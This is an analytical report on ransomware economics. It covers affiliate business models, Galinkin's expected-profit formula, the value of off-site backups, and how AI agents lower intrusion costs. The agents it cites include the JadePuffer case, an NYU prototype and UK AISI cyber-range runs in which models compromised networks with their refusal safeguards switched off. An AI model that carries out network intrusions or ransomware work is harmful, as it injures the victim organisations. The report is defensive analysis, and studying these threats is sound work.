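# AI-automated ransomware: attacker profit and whether off-site backups still reduce it

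## How a ransomware attack makes money

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that nobody can open them without a secret key. The attackers then offer to sell the key. Many groups also copy the files before encrypting them and threaten to publish them, and some skip the encryption and rely on the threat alone. Victims include companies, hospitals, schools and government bodies, and those that pay usually do so in cryptocurrency. Until about 2016 most attackers named a fixed price. They have since learned to pick richer victims, open with a high demand and haggle, as Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues recount in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (2025).

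By 2026, some of these attackers were using AI models to do the hands-on work of breaking in. The standard defence against ransomware is a backup, a spare copy of the data, because a victim who has one can refuse to buy the key. Whether that refusal still reduces attackers' profit once attacks become cheap and plentiful depends on which stages of an attack cost them money and which earn it.

### From entry to cash-out

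LockBit, a ransomware group active since 2019, is a good example because somebody broke into its management system in May 2025 and published the database. LockBit's developers rent their malware to other criminals, called affiliates, who carry out the intrusions and share the proceeds. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) uses the database to reconstruct how the business runs. The records cover December 2024 to April 2025, after a police operation had sharply cut the group's income, so they show a weaker LockBit than the one that led the trade in 2022.

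An affiliate first needs access to the victim's network. LockBit's affiliates look for remote-access services exposed to the internet, or they log in with a stolen password. Criminals get passwords by tricking staff, by searching data from earlier breaches, and by spreading infostealers, small programs that copy the logins saved on an infected computer. Meurs and colleagues cite industry reports that trace most ransomware incidents to stolen credentials. An attacker can also buy access from initial access brokers, who break into companies and sell the entry to the highest bidder, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. eSecurity Planet's *Threat Actors Leverage AI to Accelerate Ransomware Attacks Across Europe* reports that the security company CrowdStrike has identified 260 such brokers advertising access to more than 1,400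 European companies since 2024.

One compromised computer gives an intruder little leverage over a company, so he spreads to others. Along the way he secures a way back in, gains administrator rights, disables security software and maps the shared drives. LockBit's affiliates also delete the snapshots that Windows keeps on each computer, which the victim could otherwise use to restore files without paying. Then they copy selected data to cloud storage, encrypt whatever they can reach and leave a note with directions to a chat page. Copying the data before encrypting it lets the attacker demand payment both for the decryption key and for keeping the stolen files private.

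Meurs and colleagues break the negotiation that follows into six decisions. The attacker decides whether to bargain, the victim decides whether to reply, the attacker decides whether to offer a discount and then how large a one, the victim decides whether to pay, and the attacker decides whether to honour the deal or ask for more. Bargaining takes time and skill that the attacker could spend on other victims. With a small victim, the return may not justify the effort, in which case a rational attacker will name a fixed price.

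Castaño and colleagues grouped the attackers' messages from 51 of the LockBit chats by meaning and found recurring moves: an opening demand, an offer to unlock a few sample files free as proof that the key works, a deadline, threats that the data would be leaked or lost, haggling over price, and, after payment, instructions for running the decryption program. Several affiliates also referred victims to the victims' own insurance contracts, which they had found among the stolen files, and one cited the balance on a victim's bank statements.

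Attackers usually deliver the decryption key after a victim pays, which gives victims a reason to pay. Meurs and colleagues examined 119 paying victims in the records of police and an incident-response firm (a company that victims hire to contain an attack and recover from it). Three never received a key, eight received a decryption program that at first failed or worked only in part, and at least nine faced a further demand after paying. These are probably undercounts, since victims do not always report what happened afterwards. The pattern still fits attackers who want future victims to believe that they will get a key if they pay.

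*Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) reports that when a victim agrees to pay, a hired negotiator usually talks to the attackers, buys the cryptocurrency through an exchange or a trading desk that handles large private purchases, and sends it to the attackers' address. The attackers then divide the money. From 16 of the 19 LockBit payment addresses that Castaño and colleagues traced, between 19 and 20 per cent of the money went to an address that the group apparently kept for itself, and the rest presumably went to the affiliate.

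The last step is turning the coins into spendable money. Most ransoms are still paid in Bitcoin, even though anyone can read its transactions, because it is liquid and easy to use, a researcher at the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis told BeInCrypto. Some LockBit affiliates offered a discount of around 20 per cent to victims who would pay in Monero, which hides transactions better. Much of the LockBit money that researchers could trace ended up at ordinary exchanges, either directly or through intermediate addresses. Criminals can also pay others to launder the money. Chinese-language laundering networks now offer a full range of services and have handled about a fifth of all illicit cryptocurrency, not just ransoms, over five years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026).

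### Who does the work

This arrangement is called ransomware-as-a-service. The operators write and maintain the malware, run the payment portal and publish stolen data when a victim refuses to pay. The affiliates choose victims, break in or buy access, deploy the malware and usually negotiate the ransom. Affiliates take the larger share of the ransom, and Cable and colleagues found that their percentage tends to rise with its size. Affiliates also move freely between groups. One victim was hacked by RansomHub but found himself negotiating with LockBit, because the affiliate had switched groups and taken the victim's data along.

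In February 2022, a Ukrainian researcher leaked more than 168,000 internal messages from Conti, then one of the largest groups, which showed how many people this work takes. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, read the messages and found that Conti ran much like an ordinary software firm, with salaries, team leaders, expense claims and a personnel department. One manager alone listed a main team of 52 people, 16 reverse engineers (who take software apart to learn how it works), six researchers and four people gathering open-source intelligence. Conti recruited through job sites as well as criminal forums, and some recruits did not know what their employer did. Most of the work was dull, such as keeping servers running, fixing bugs and testing malware against antivirus products.

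The profit from a ransomware attack depends partly on how much work has to be repeated for each victim. Once programmers have written an encryption program, a hundred affiliates can use it at little extra expense, and the encryption itself runs without supervision. But somebody has to break into each network separately, because each has its own layout and defences, and the intruder must read the results of one command before choosing the next. Somebody also has to read each victim's stolen contracts and accounts to set a price. Bargaining can take a long time too. Of 237 negotiation transcripts that Meurs and colleagues collected, 85 ran to more than 50 messages, and none of the 43 with ten messages or fewer ended in a payment. The transcripts come from well-known groups, so they may overstate how much effort an ordinary attacker puts in.

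Labour of this kind need not be expert. Of the 75 accounts in LockBit's leaked panel, 62 carried the label "newbie".

### What a backup can and cannot restore

A backup is a copy of data that an organisation can use to rebuild its systems after losing the original. Whether it survives an attack depends on where it is kept and who can reach it. A local backup is kept on the same premises, often on a drive attached to the computer or on a server in the same network. It protects against a broken disk and is quick to restore from, but an intruder who controls the network can usually reach it. In *Offline backups in an online world* (2019), a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), James L reports numerous incidents in which ransomware encrypted the original data and also the attached USB and network drives that held the backups.

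An off-site backup is a copy kept in a different place from the network it protects, such as another building or a cloud service. The distance protects it from fire and flood, but if a cloud store stays logged in to the office network, an intruder there can reach it like any other folder. Under the 3-2-1 rule, an organisation keeps three copies on two devices, with one copy off-site. James L points out that it can do this without having a single copy offline.

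An offline backup, or cold backup, is connected to the live systems only while it takes a new copy. One example is a drive kept unplugged between backups. The owner of a cloud store can't unplug it, but can get much the same effect by making it refuse all connections except while a backup is running.

An unchangeable, or immutable, backup can stay connected because the storage service rejects any request to alter or delete a copy before a set date. NCSC's 2024 guidance, *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, recommends this along with milder protections, such as a hidden holding area from which the owner can recover deleted copies for a while. It also warns that blocking deletion is not enough, because an attacker may instead lock the owner out of every account, destroy the key that protects the stored copies, or fill the store with corrupted versions until the good ones expire.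 A Conti recruiting notice asked for intruders who could deal with backups as well as security software.

An off-site copy may be offline, unchangeable, both or neither. Its value depends on whether it is recoverable, meaning that it survives the attack and can restore operations. Even if the attacker doesn't touch it, a copy can prove unrecoverable if it was set up incorrectly, is out of date or has never been tested by restoring from it.

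Even when a victim successfully restores files from a backup, any work done since the last copy is lost, and the business may stand idle during the restoration. Restoring files also does not remove the intruder. Meurs and colleagues describe two victims who restored their data without fully cleaning their systems and were attacked again almost immediately. If the attacker stole a copy of the data, he can still demand money for not publishing it.

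### Three kinds of AI involvement

Reports of "AI ransomware" cover very different things. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026), published by the security company Bitdefender, sorts them into three classes.

In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malware, often in bulk. Bitdefender's example is APT36, a Pakistani espionage group that produced new malware daily, much of it faulty. One password-stealing program still had a blank placeholder instead of the address it was supposed to send the passwords to. The group's hacking, however, "remain[ed] a manual effort", according to Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues in *APT36*.

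In an AI-assisted attack, people still make the tools and use a model only to work faster. Bitdefender classes the espionage campaign described in its *SilkParasite* as AI-assisted, and The Times of Central Asia reports that skilled developers wrote most of the campaign's code. Another example is the ransomware group FunkSec, which used AI for parts of its code and for the templates of its phishing emails. According to Digital Watch's *AI tools underpin a new wave of ransomware*, a flaw in FunkSec's encryption let the antivirus company Avast build a free decryption tool.

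In an AI-operated attack, the model replaces the person who chose the commands, read the results and adjusted. In July 2026, the cloud-security company Sysdig documented such an attack, which it named JadePuffer. Constantin (2026) reports it in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from end to end. The agent scouted the target, stole credentials, moved through the network and destroyed data, according to The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026). It recovered from one failed login in 31 seconds and wrote its own ransom note.

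Calling the attack "solo" overstates the AI's independence. Sysdig's Michael Clark later explained that a person had set up and directed the operation, supplied its servers and picked the victim, and that somebody had obtained the database credentials beforehand (reported in Сизов, 2026, *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*, a Ukrainian news report). Attacks that divide the work between people and AI may well be common. In a 3AM ransomware intrusion at a British school, a person seems to have chosen the tasks while a model handled the retries. But JadePuffer was not an isolated case. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several independent operations, including ransomware groups, in which commercial models carried out attack work on their own.

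The three classes affect different parts of the business. Cheaper malware changes little for an affiliate who already rents it. A model that carries out the intrusion does work that a person would otherwise have to repeat for every victim.

### Five quantities

Whether all this pays comes down to five quantities. An attempt here means one attack on one organisation, whether or not it works.

- **Attack cost (c)** is what the attacker spends on one attempt, in money and paid labour. It includes any fee to an access broker, the hours or computing time that go into the intrusion, and the bargaining.
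- **Success rate (s)** is the probability that an attempt locks or steals the victim's data. Entry, spreading, copying and encryption all have to go well enough for that.
- **Payment probability (q)** is the probability that a victim pays, given that the attack succeeded. The victim settles this during the negotiation, with one eye on the backups.
- **Payment size (x)** is the amount a paying victim hands over, which after haggling may be far below the amount first demanded. It is the whole sum, before operator and affiliate divide it.
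- **Attack volume (N)** is the number of attempts in a given period. It depends on how many victims the attackers can find and how many they can work on at once.

The first four give the average profit on one attempt, s × q × x − c. The cost c is an average over all attempts, because bargaining costs arise only when an attempt succeeds. It excludes the salaries of the people who write the malware, because a group pays those regardless of how many attempts its affiliates make.

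A recoverable backup lowers q, the chance that the victim pays, by giving the victim another way to get the files back. It does not lower s, the chance that the intruder locks the files in the first place. AI-operated intrusion first lowers c, the cost of an attack, by replacing paid hours. It may also raise N, the number of attacks, because a model, unlike a skilled intruder, can run in many copies. It could raise or lower s, depending on whether the model breaks in more reliably than the person it replaces.

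## The expected value of one attack

Galinkin (2021), in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, put dollar figures into this formula. Galinkin, who worked for the security company Rapid7, wanted to find out which quantities defenders could change to make ransomware unprofitable. He settled on the chance that the victim pays, and his preferred way to lower it was off-site backups. His prices and survey results date from 2017 to 2021, so his dollar figures describe ransomware before AI models could carry out intrusions, but the formula works equally well with newer numbers.

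### The attacker as gambler

Galinkin treats each attempt as a lottery ticket that costs the attacker c. With probability s × q, the attack succeeds and the victim pays x, which leaves the attacker with a profit of x − c. Otherwise he loses c. Weighting the two results by their probabilities gives the average profit already stated, s × q × x − c. The cost appears in full because the attacker spends it either way.

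Earlier researchers mostly modelled ransomware as a game in which attacker and defender each anticipate the other's response, and several borrowed from the economics of kidnapping. Galinkin thinks these models overstate the attacker's interest in any one victim. He sees most ransomware as a crime of opportunity, more like a mugging than a planned operation against a chosen company. Attackers look for any weak network, and if one victim refuses to pay, they try another. Such an attacker needs to know how often victims pay on average, but can ignore the plans of any particular firm. Galinkin also assumes that the attacker has already worked out the best ransom to demand, so the victim only decides whether to pay it.

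If the average profit per attempt is positive, the attacker has no reason to stop, because each further attempt raises the expected total by the same amount. Someone who starts with b dollars and makes k attempts can expect to end up with b + k(s × q × x − c). Galinkin simulated 1,000 attempts with a cost of $4,200 per attempt, a ransom of $170,404 and three different chances of collecting it. The expected total is about $12.8 million at a 10 per cent chance, $47.3 million at 30.24 per cent and $81 million at 50 per cent.

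Galinkin calls the potential payoff infinite, a result he concedes holds only in an idealised world with unlimited money and no police. Any business that makes money on each sale would also have an infinite payoff if it could go on selling forever on the same terms. Rapid7's *Slot Machines and Cybercrime*, a plain-language version of the paper, adds that victims can pay only so much before they give up. Still, the next attempt is worth making as long as the average profit is positive and conditions stay the same.

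Attacking is also less risky than playing a lottery. With Galinkin's numbers, about 70 per cent of attempts lose money, but one average payment covers the cost of 40 attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is under 3 per cent.

### Where the numbers came from

Galinkin estimated the attack cost, c, by adding three black-market prices, choosing high figures. The first was $3,000 for the ransomware, the top price of a do-it-yourself kit in Carbon Black's *Dark Web Ransomware Economy Growing at an Annual Rate of 2,500%* (2017). The median kit cost $10.50. The other two prices come from Deloitte's *Black-market ecosystem* (2018), a study of what criminals charge each other. One was $400 for access, which is what one seller charged to install a customer's malware on 1,000 computers in the United States. The other was $800 for a month's use of a loader, a small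 program that fetches other malware and installs it on the victim's machine. The total is c = $4,200.

The success rate of 54 per cent comes from Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2021* (2021), a survey of 5,400 IT managers at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees. Of the 2,006 who reported an attack in the previous year, 54 per cent said the criminals had encrypted data. The payment probability of 56 per cent comes from Kaspersky's *Over half of ransomware victims pay the ransom* (2021).

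Galinkin used two figures for the ransom payment. The lower, $170,404, is the average among the 282 organisations that told Sophos exactly what they had paid. The higher, $312,493, is the average that organisations in the United States, Canada and Europe paid in 2020, according to Unit 42 (2021), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

### Profit and break-even

With the lower payment, an average attempt brings in

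0.54 × 0.56 × $170,404 = $51,530.

Subtracting the cost of $4,200 leaves a profit of $47,330.

Setting the profit to zero shows how far each quantity would have to move before the attacker earned nothing. The break-even payment is c / (s × q), or $13,889, about a twelfth of the average that Sophos found. The break-even payment probability is c / (s × x):

$4,200 / (0.54 × $170,404) = 4.56 per cent.

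At the higher payment, an attacker with these costs breaks even if 2.49 per cent of victims pay, so more than 97 per cent would have to refuse before the attacker stopped making money. To get the same result by raising costs, defenders would have to push the cost of an attack, c, from $4,200 to $51,530.

Galinkin also calculated the profit if the payment probability halves, to 28 per cent. At the lower payment, profit falls by 54 per cent, to $21,565. It falls by more than half because revenue halves while the cost stays the same. At the higher payment, profit falls to $43,049. He remarks that a software engineer in Europe could earn a similar amount, so a rational criminal might prefer the job, but this compares a year's salary with the profit from one attempt. Even at the lower payment, an attacker who made one attempt a month would average about $259,000 a year.

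The paper contains some arithmetic errors. Galinkin gives the original profit at the higher payment as about $170,800, but this leaves out the success rate. Including it lowers the profit to about $90,300. He did include the success rate when he halved the payment probability, q, so his printed figures suggest that halving q removes three-quarters of the profit in this case, when it actually removes 52 per cent.

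He also writes that, with 56 per cent of victims paying, an attack would have to cost 1.7857 times the payment to remove the incentive. This inverts the ratio. An attack breaks even when the payment is 1.7857 (1 / 0.56) times the cost, so the incentive disappears once the cost reaches 56 per cent of the payment, or 30 per cent if one also counts failed attacks.

Rapid7's version has a different error. It gives the attacker's break-even cost at the higher payment as $127,747, which matches the 73 per cent success rate Sophos had found a year earlier. A rate of 54 per cent gives $94,498. The calculations for the lower payment are correct in both versions, as are the paper's two break-even probabilities.

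### Which quantities matter most

Revenue in the lower case is about twelve times the cost, so profit depends heavily on revenue and very little on cost. If the payment probability falls by 1 per cent of its value, from 56 to 55.44 per cent, the attacker loses $515 per attempt, or about 1.09 per cent of his profit. If the cost falls by 1 per cent, he saves $42, which raises his profit by about 0.09 per cent. Larger changes follow the same pattern.

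| Change to the lower case | Profit per attempt | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | $47,330 | |
| Payment probability, success rate or payment size halves | $21,565 | −54% |
| Attack cost doubles | $43,130 | −9% |
| Attack cost halves | $49,430 | +4% |
| Attack cost falls to zero | $51,530 | +9% |

The success rate, the payment probability and the payment size are in the same row because the formula multiplies them together, so cutting any one of them by a given proportion has the same effect on the attacker's expected profit. For example, a defence that stops half of the intrusions that would otherwise succeed reduces that profit as much as backups that lead half of the paying victims to refuse.

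Making attacks cheaper does not change how much the attacker loses when victims become less likely to pay. Each percentage point off the payment probability, q, reduces his expected profit by 0.01 × s × x, or about $920 per attempt in the lower case. Backups that lower q by ten points would reduce it by about $9,200 per attempt, whether he spent $4,200 on the attempt or nothing. Even if the cost fell from $4,200 to zero, a fall in q from 56 to 51.4 per cent would cancel the saving.

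Cheaper attacks make it harder to eliminate the profit, because the break-even payment probability falls in proportion to the cost. Halving the cost lowers it from 4.56 to 2.28 per cent. Lowering q reduces profit by the largest proportion when the attacker is barely making money. If an attempt cost $40,000, a 1 per cent fall in q would cut profit by about 4.5 per cent. As the cost approaches zero, the reduction from the same fall approaches 1 per cent.

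### Why Galinkin recommends backups

Galinkin reached his recommendation by ruling out the alternatives. He sees little hope of reducing the payment size. Victims pay in cryptocurrency, so a ban or a collapse in its price might make ransoms worth less, but criminals could switch to gift cards or another hard-to-trace payment. He is no more hopeful about raising the attacker's costs. The police would have to close nearly all the markets where criminals buy tools and access, and the trade has survived every takedown so far. Skilled groups could also write their own software, which might cost them less per attack than a $3,000 kit after the initial investment.

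Defenders can more directly influence the other two factors, the chance that an attack succeeds and the chance that the victim pays. To reduce the first, Galinkin supports ordinary security measures such as spam filters, staff training and closing exposed services. The attacker spends money before he knows the result, so he loses money on every failed attempt. No defence stops every attack, so Galinkin also looks for ways to help victims refuse to pay after an attack succeeds.

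Galinkin rejects insurance as a way to reduce the attacker's profit, since the attacker receives the same money whether the victim or the insurer pays. Insurance may even make victims more likely to pay, as the LockBit affiliates who quoted victims' own insurance contracts to them evidently believed. Free decryption tools do let victims recover without paying, but developers repair their malware once a tool appears. When Galinkin wrote, the No More Ransom project offered tools for more than 150 ransomware families, though not for some of the most popular ones.

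The attacker earns nothing from an off-site backup and cannot defeat it by updating his encryption program. Galinkin adds that it shortens the clean-up and spares the victim the embarrassment of having paid. He wants governments to offer financial incentives for backups, and suggests changing the American tax rules that let a company deduct a ransom as a business expense.

These arguments are sensible, but the ranking does not follow from the model. In the formula, halving s has the same effect as halving q. To show that backups beat better security, Galinkin would need to know how much a given amount of spending lowers each one, and he has no such figures. He also doesn't measure how much backups lower the probability of payment. The fall from 56 to 28 per cent is hypothetical, with no evidence that any level of backup use would cause it. The only support in his sources is indirect. Sophos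 noticed that the industry most able to restore from backups was also the least likely to pay.

Suppose that victims with a recoverable backup never pay, and that all other victims still pay 56 per cent of the time. Half of all victims would then need a recoverable backup to halve the payment probability, and about 92 per cent would need one to lower it to the break-even level of 4.56 per cent. Both figures are too low if some victims pay despite having a backup, for instance to stop the attacker from publishing stolen files.

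Galinkin also makes backups look cheaper and more reliable than they are. He says they tend to cost much less than a ransom, but a company pays for backups every year and faces a ransom only after a successful attack, so the comparison should include the chance of one. In its version, Rapid7 makes a weaker claim about cost, that a backup often costs no more than paying the ransom. It also says the owner is "guaranteed" to get the data back, which is true only if the backup is recoverable.

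### What counts as one attempt

Galinkin's weakest input is probably the attack cost. He assigns the whole $4,200 to a single attempt, but an attacker can reuse a ransomware kit, the $400 buys access to 1,000 computers, and the loader subscription lasts a month. Deloitte estimated that running an entire ransomware campaign cost $1,044 a month on average and $2,625 at the high end. An attacker who spread Galinkin's purchases over ten attempts would spend $420 on each.

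On the other hand, Galinkin includes no wages. His list of expenses suits a criminal who sends malware to thousands of computers and waits to see who pays. It omits the hours an intruder spends moving through a company's network and then negotiating the ransom. His figure could therefore be too high or too low. The error has little effect on the profit, since the cost is such a small part of the calculation, but it changes the break-even probability in proportion. If c is really a tenth of his figure, the payment probability at which attackers would give up also falls to a tenth.

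He also leaves out the commission that affiliates pay, although he notes that most ransomware services charge a share of the ransom instead of a flat fee. At 20 per cent, the usual LockBit rate, an affiliate pays about $10,300 per attempt on average, more than twice the entire attack cost in the model. The affiliate no longer has to buy the $3,000 kit, so his own profit comes to about $40,000. With the 40 per cent share that Deloitte lists for a service called GandCrab, it would be just under $30,000. The commission doesn't reduce the combined profit of operator and affiliate, but it does affect the point at which affiliates would leave the trade.

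The success rate is also hard to define. Sophos asked about attacks that had already affected several computers, so a malicious email that a spam filter caught would not count, though it may well have been an attempt. If only one attempt in ten got as far as the attacks in the survey, the true success rate would be 5.4 per cent, and at $4,200 an attempt the average profit would be $953. But the cost per attempt would presumably be much lower too if attempts were defined this broadly. Rapid7's version notes that nobody knows how many attacks criminals launch, and assumes for simplicity that every attack reaches a machine.

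### Home users and company ransoms

The formula is exact if all its inputs describe the same attacks, but Galinkin's inputs describe different groups of victims. Kaspersky's figure of 56 per cent comes from a survey of 15,000 consumers, in which 65 per cent of victims aged 35 to 44 had paid but only 11 per cent of those over 55. The ransoms are those of companies with hundreds or thousands of employees.

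The Sophos report that Galinkin used for his other inputs has a better figure for q: 32 per cent of the organisations whose data the attackers had encrypted paid to get it back. This reduces the profit in the lower case to $25,246, little more than half of what he calculated, though ransomware is still very profitable. The break-even probability stays the same because it does not depend on q, but attackers in 2021 were closer to it than Galinkin thought.

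He also wrongly describes the $170,404 average as an American figure. It covers payers in all the countries surveyed. The average across the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany and Australia was $214,096.

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that attackers encrypted data in 56 per cent of attacks and that 48 per cent of those victims paid. The median payment was $769,000. The formula uses the mean payment rather than the median, because only the mean, multiplied by the number of payments, gives the attackers' total income. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) puts the mean payment among the negotiating firm's clients at $1,880,612 in the second quarter of 2026 and the median at $150,000. A few very large payments over stolen data, notably from law firms, account for most of the difference.

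Ransom payments were also skewed in 2021. The most common payment in the Sophos survey was $10,000, less than the break-even payment of $13,889, while two victims paid $3.2 million each. An attacker who makes hundreds of attempts can expect to earn close to the average, but one who makes only a handful may never receive a large payment.

Firms that negotiate with attackers can supply the payment probability and the average payment for the same set of victims, whereas Galinkin's estimate combines figures from different populations. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that just under 21 per cent of 29 clients of GuidePoint, a security company, paid in the third quarter of 2026, at an average of $321,000, or about $66,000 per case. A year earlier, half of its clients had paid an average of $240,000, or $120,000 per case. The average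 payment rose by a third, but the attackers' revenue per case fell by almost half because so many more victims refused to pay. Only about six clients paid in 2026, so the exact figures deserve little weight. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* reports that 23 per cent of Coveware's clients paid an average of roughly $377,000, or about $87,000 per case. Galinkin's inputs imply $95,400 per case at the lower payment.

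### Arrest, volume and choice of victim

Galinkin's formula omits the risk of arrest, though he expects that risk to drive attackers away before their profits reach zero. If an attacker would pay $1 million to stay out of prison, a 1 per cent chance of arrest per attempt is equivalent to an extra cost of $10,000. Including that cost would raise the break-even payment probability from 4.56 to about 15.4 per cent, so backups would not have to lower the payment probability nearly as far to make attacks unprofitable. Many attackers live in countries that will not arrest them, and for them the original figure is more accurate.

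The model also assumes that the odds, payoff and cost of an attack stay the same however many attacks are made. It gives the expected profit from one attack but cannot predict the number of attacks, which may rise even as each one earns less. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026.

The lottery comparison fits least well where attackers choose their victims and set the ransom. In Sophos' 2026 survey, the median demand was about $140,000 for organisations with revenue below $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion, which suggests that attackers study a victim's finances before setting the ransom. A ransomware group can also look for victims who are rich, poorly defended and unable to restore their files. If it does, its attempts will earn more than survey averages imply, and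 good backups may protect a company partly by diverting attackers to other victims. Galinkin's model cannot represent this choice of victims, which requires a model in which attackers and defenders respond to each other.

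## What an attack costs and how far AI lowers it

Galinkin's $4,200 figure covers software and access but not people's time. AI mostly saves time, so much of its effect is on an expense the figure leaves out. The full cost of an attack has six parts: access, tools, skilled labour, negotiation, laundering and the risk of arrest. AI can do much of the labour and some of the negotiation, but it reduces the other four much less.

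### What the attacker pays for

Chainalysis traced at least $14 million in payments to access brokers in 2025, against about $820 million in ransoms (*Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, 2026). On these figures, attackers spent less than 2 per cent of their income on access. The true share is uncertain, because brokers also buy from one another, some of their customers don't use ransomware, and many attackers never use a broker. An AI model can do some of a broker's work, such as searching for exposed services, but even if access were free, ransomware attackers as a whole would save very little.

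Tools include the encryption program and the servers behind it. AI makes malware cheaper to write, but an affiliate who rents it gains only if the developers lower their commission. Badly made tools can reduce an attacker's income. Chainalysis mentions VolkLocker, a strain whose weak encryption let some victims recover their files without paying.

Models can now do much of the skilled labour that an intruder would otherwise repeat for every victim. The saving depends on hours and wages, which criminals seldom disclose. For example, if an intruder spends 50 hours on a network and values each hour at $50, the labour adds $2,500 to Galinkin's figure of $4,200, for a total of $6,700. If a model does the same work for $168, the median price in a recent British test, the total falls to $4,368.

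Attackers negotiate only after an attack succeeds, so at Galinkin's 54% success rate, a negotiation that takes $1,000 of labor adds $540 to the cost of the average attempt. Chainalysis notes that ransomware groups were already experimenting with AI-driven negotiation in mid-2025. Automation may matter most for small victims, who were seldom worth an attacker's time to negotiate with, because a model costs so little to run that an attacker could negotiate with every victim.

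Laundering is different because launderers usually take a percentage. If they kept 20 per cent, the average revenue in Galinkin's lower case would fall from $51,530 to $41,224 per attempt, and the break-even payment probability would rise from 4.56 to 5.7 per cent. The fee mainly pays for accounts, contacts and a willingness to handle dirty money, none of which a language model supplies. But a percentage fee cannot by itself make an attack unprofitable, because the attacker would still keep the other 80 per cent of whatever came in.

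The last part is the risk of arrest. TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* identifies affiliates in countries that cooperate with foreign police, and finds that access brokers and other suppliers hide their activities less carefully than ransomware groups do. AI could reduce the risk a little by reducing the number of accomplices who could leak information. Leaks exposed how both Conti and LockBit worked. But a criminal who uses a commercial model leaves a record with the company that runs it.

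### Why network access became cheaper

The average price of access to a victim's network fell 69 per cent, from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Chainalysis published the figures, which come from Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime-prevention company. Darkweb IQ attributes the drop to more automated methods of gathering access, AI-assisted tools and large numbers of logins stolen by infostealers. It told Chainalysis that together these produced "an oversupply of cheap but operationally constrained inventory", meaning access that does not let the buyer do much.

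Darkweb IQ does not divide the fall among these causes, but AI that can carry out an intrusion probably explains little of it. The training organisation SANS, drawing on Chainalysis, puts the average price in 2025 at about $671. If the figures are comparable, $756 of the $988 fall had happened by then. No model finished even the easier of two British tests of network intrusion, described below, until April 2026. Simpler uses of AI, such as writing phishing emails or sorting stolen logins, could have contributed from the start.

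The number of offers also suggests a glut, at least at first. Darkweb IQ counted 646 private offers of access in January 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and 1,127 in June. By January 2026 the count had fallen to 675, below the monthly average for 2025, yet the price that quarter was about a third below the 2025 average. Unsold offers may have piled up, the offers may have become worse, or each one may have become cheaper to produce, with or without AI.

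The average price of access can fall even if no individual network becomes cheaper to enter. If brokers have ten offers at $1,000 each and add twenty at $100, the average drops to $400, but the first ten cost as much as before. Something like this seems to have happened. Darkweb IQ says tested access with administrator rights at a large company still fetches a premium. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), a study of five criminal forums in the second half of 2025, found brokers asking higher prices and focusing more on large organisations.

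Stolen credentials therefore probably explain more of the fall than AI does, though AI may have helped to steal them. The cause makes little difference to an attacker with average victims, because even the full saving of $988 would raise the profit in Galinkin's lower case by only 2 per cent.

### What controlled tests cost

In 2025 Raz, Udeshi and colleagues at New York University built a laboratory prototype in which a language model planned and carried out the main steps of a ransomware attack on a single machine. They described it in their paper *Ransomware 3.0*. The security company ESET found a copy and at first thought criminals had made it. A full run cost about 70 cents at commercial prices. This did not include breaking in or spreading through a network, which take most of the skilled labour, because the prototype started on a computer it could already use.

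Later tests do include spreading through a network. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test how well advanced models can attack them. One of these, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended company network in which the designers planted a 32-step attack route. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

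Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, this time without planting a route for the attacker, and NCSC reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did the same in 11 runs, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, although AISI thinks more time or different prompting might have helped it.

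*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both runs cost between $10 and $11 an hour, so the newer model's was cheaper almost entirely because it finished sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

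These prices depend on the test conditions. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, so the test could not show whether staff would have noticed and removed the intruder. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they began with a foothold that a criminal would have to buy or find. AISI plans to test entry and movement inside the network separately in the next version.

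Other features of the test have a less obvious effect. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network gives an intruder less to search but also fewer ways in. The models also had no internet access, which a criminal's model would have. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

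The $168 covers only the computing for an intrusion. A ransomware attack also has the costs of gaining initial access, negotiating the ransom and laundering the payment. The figure is also a median, so the mean could be higher if a few runs were long and expensive. It is still the best available estimate of what the labour costs when a model does it, and even several times that amount would be small beside an average ransom.

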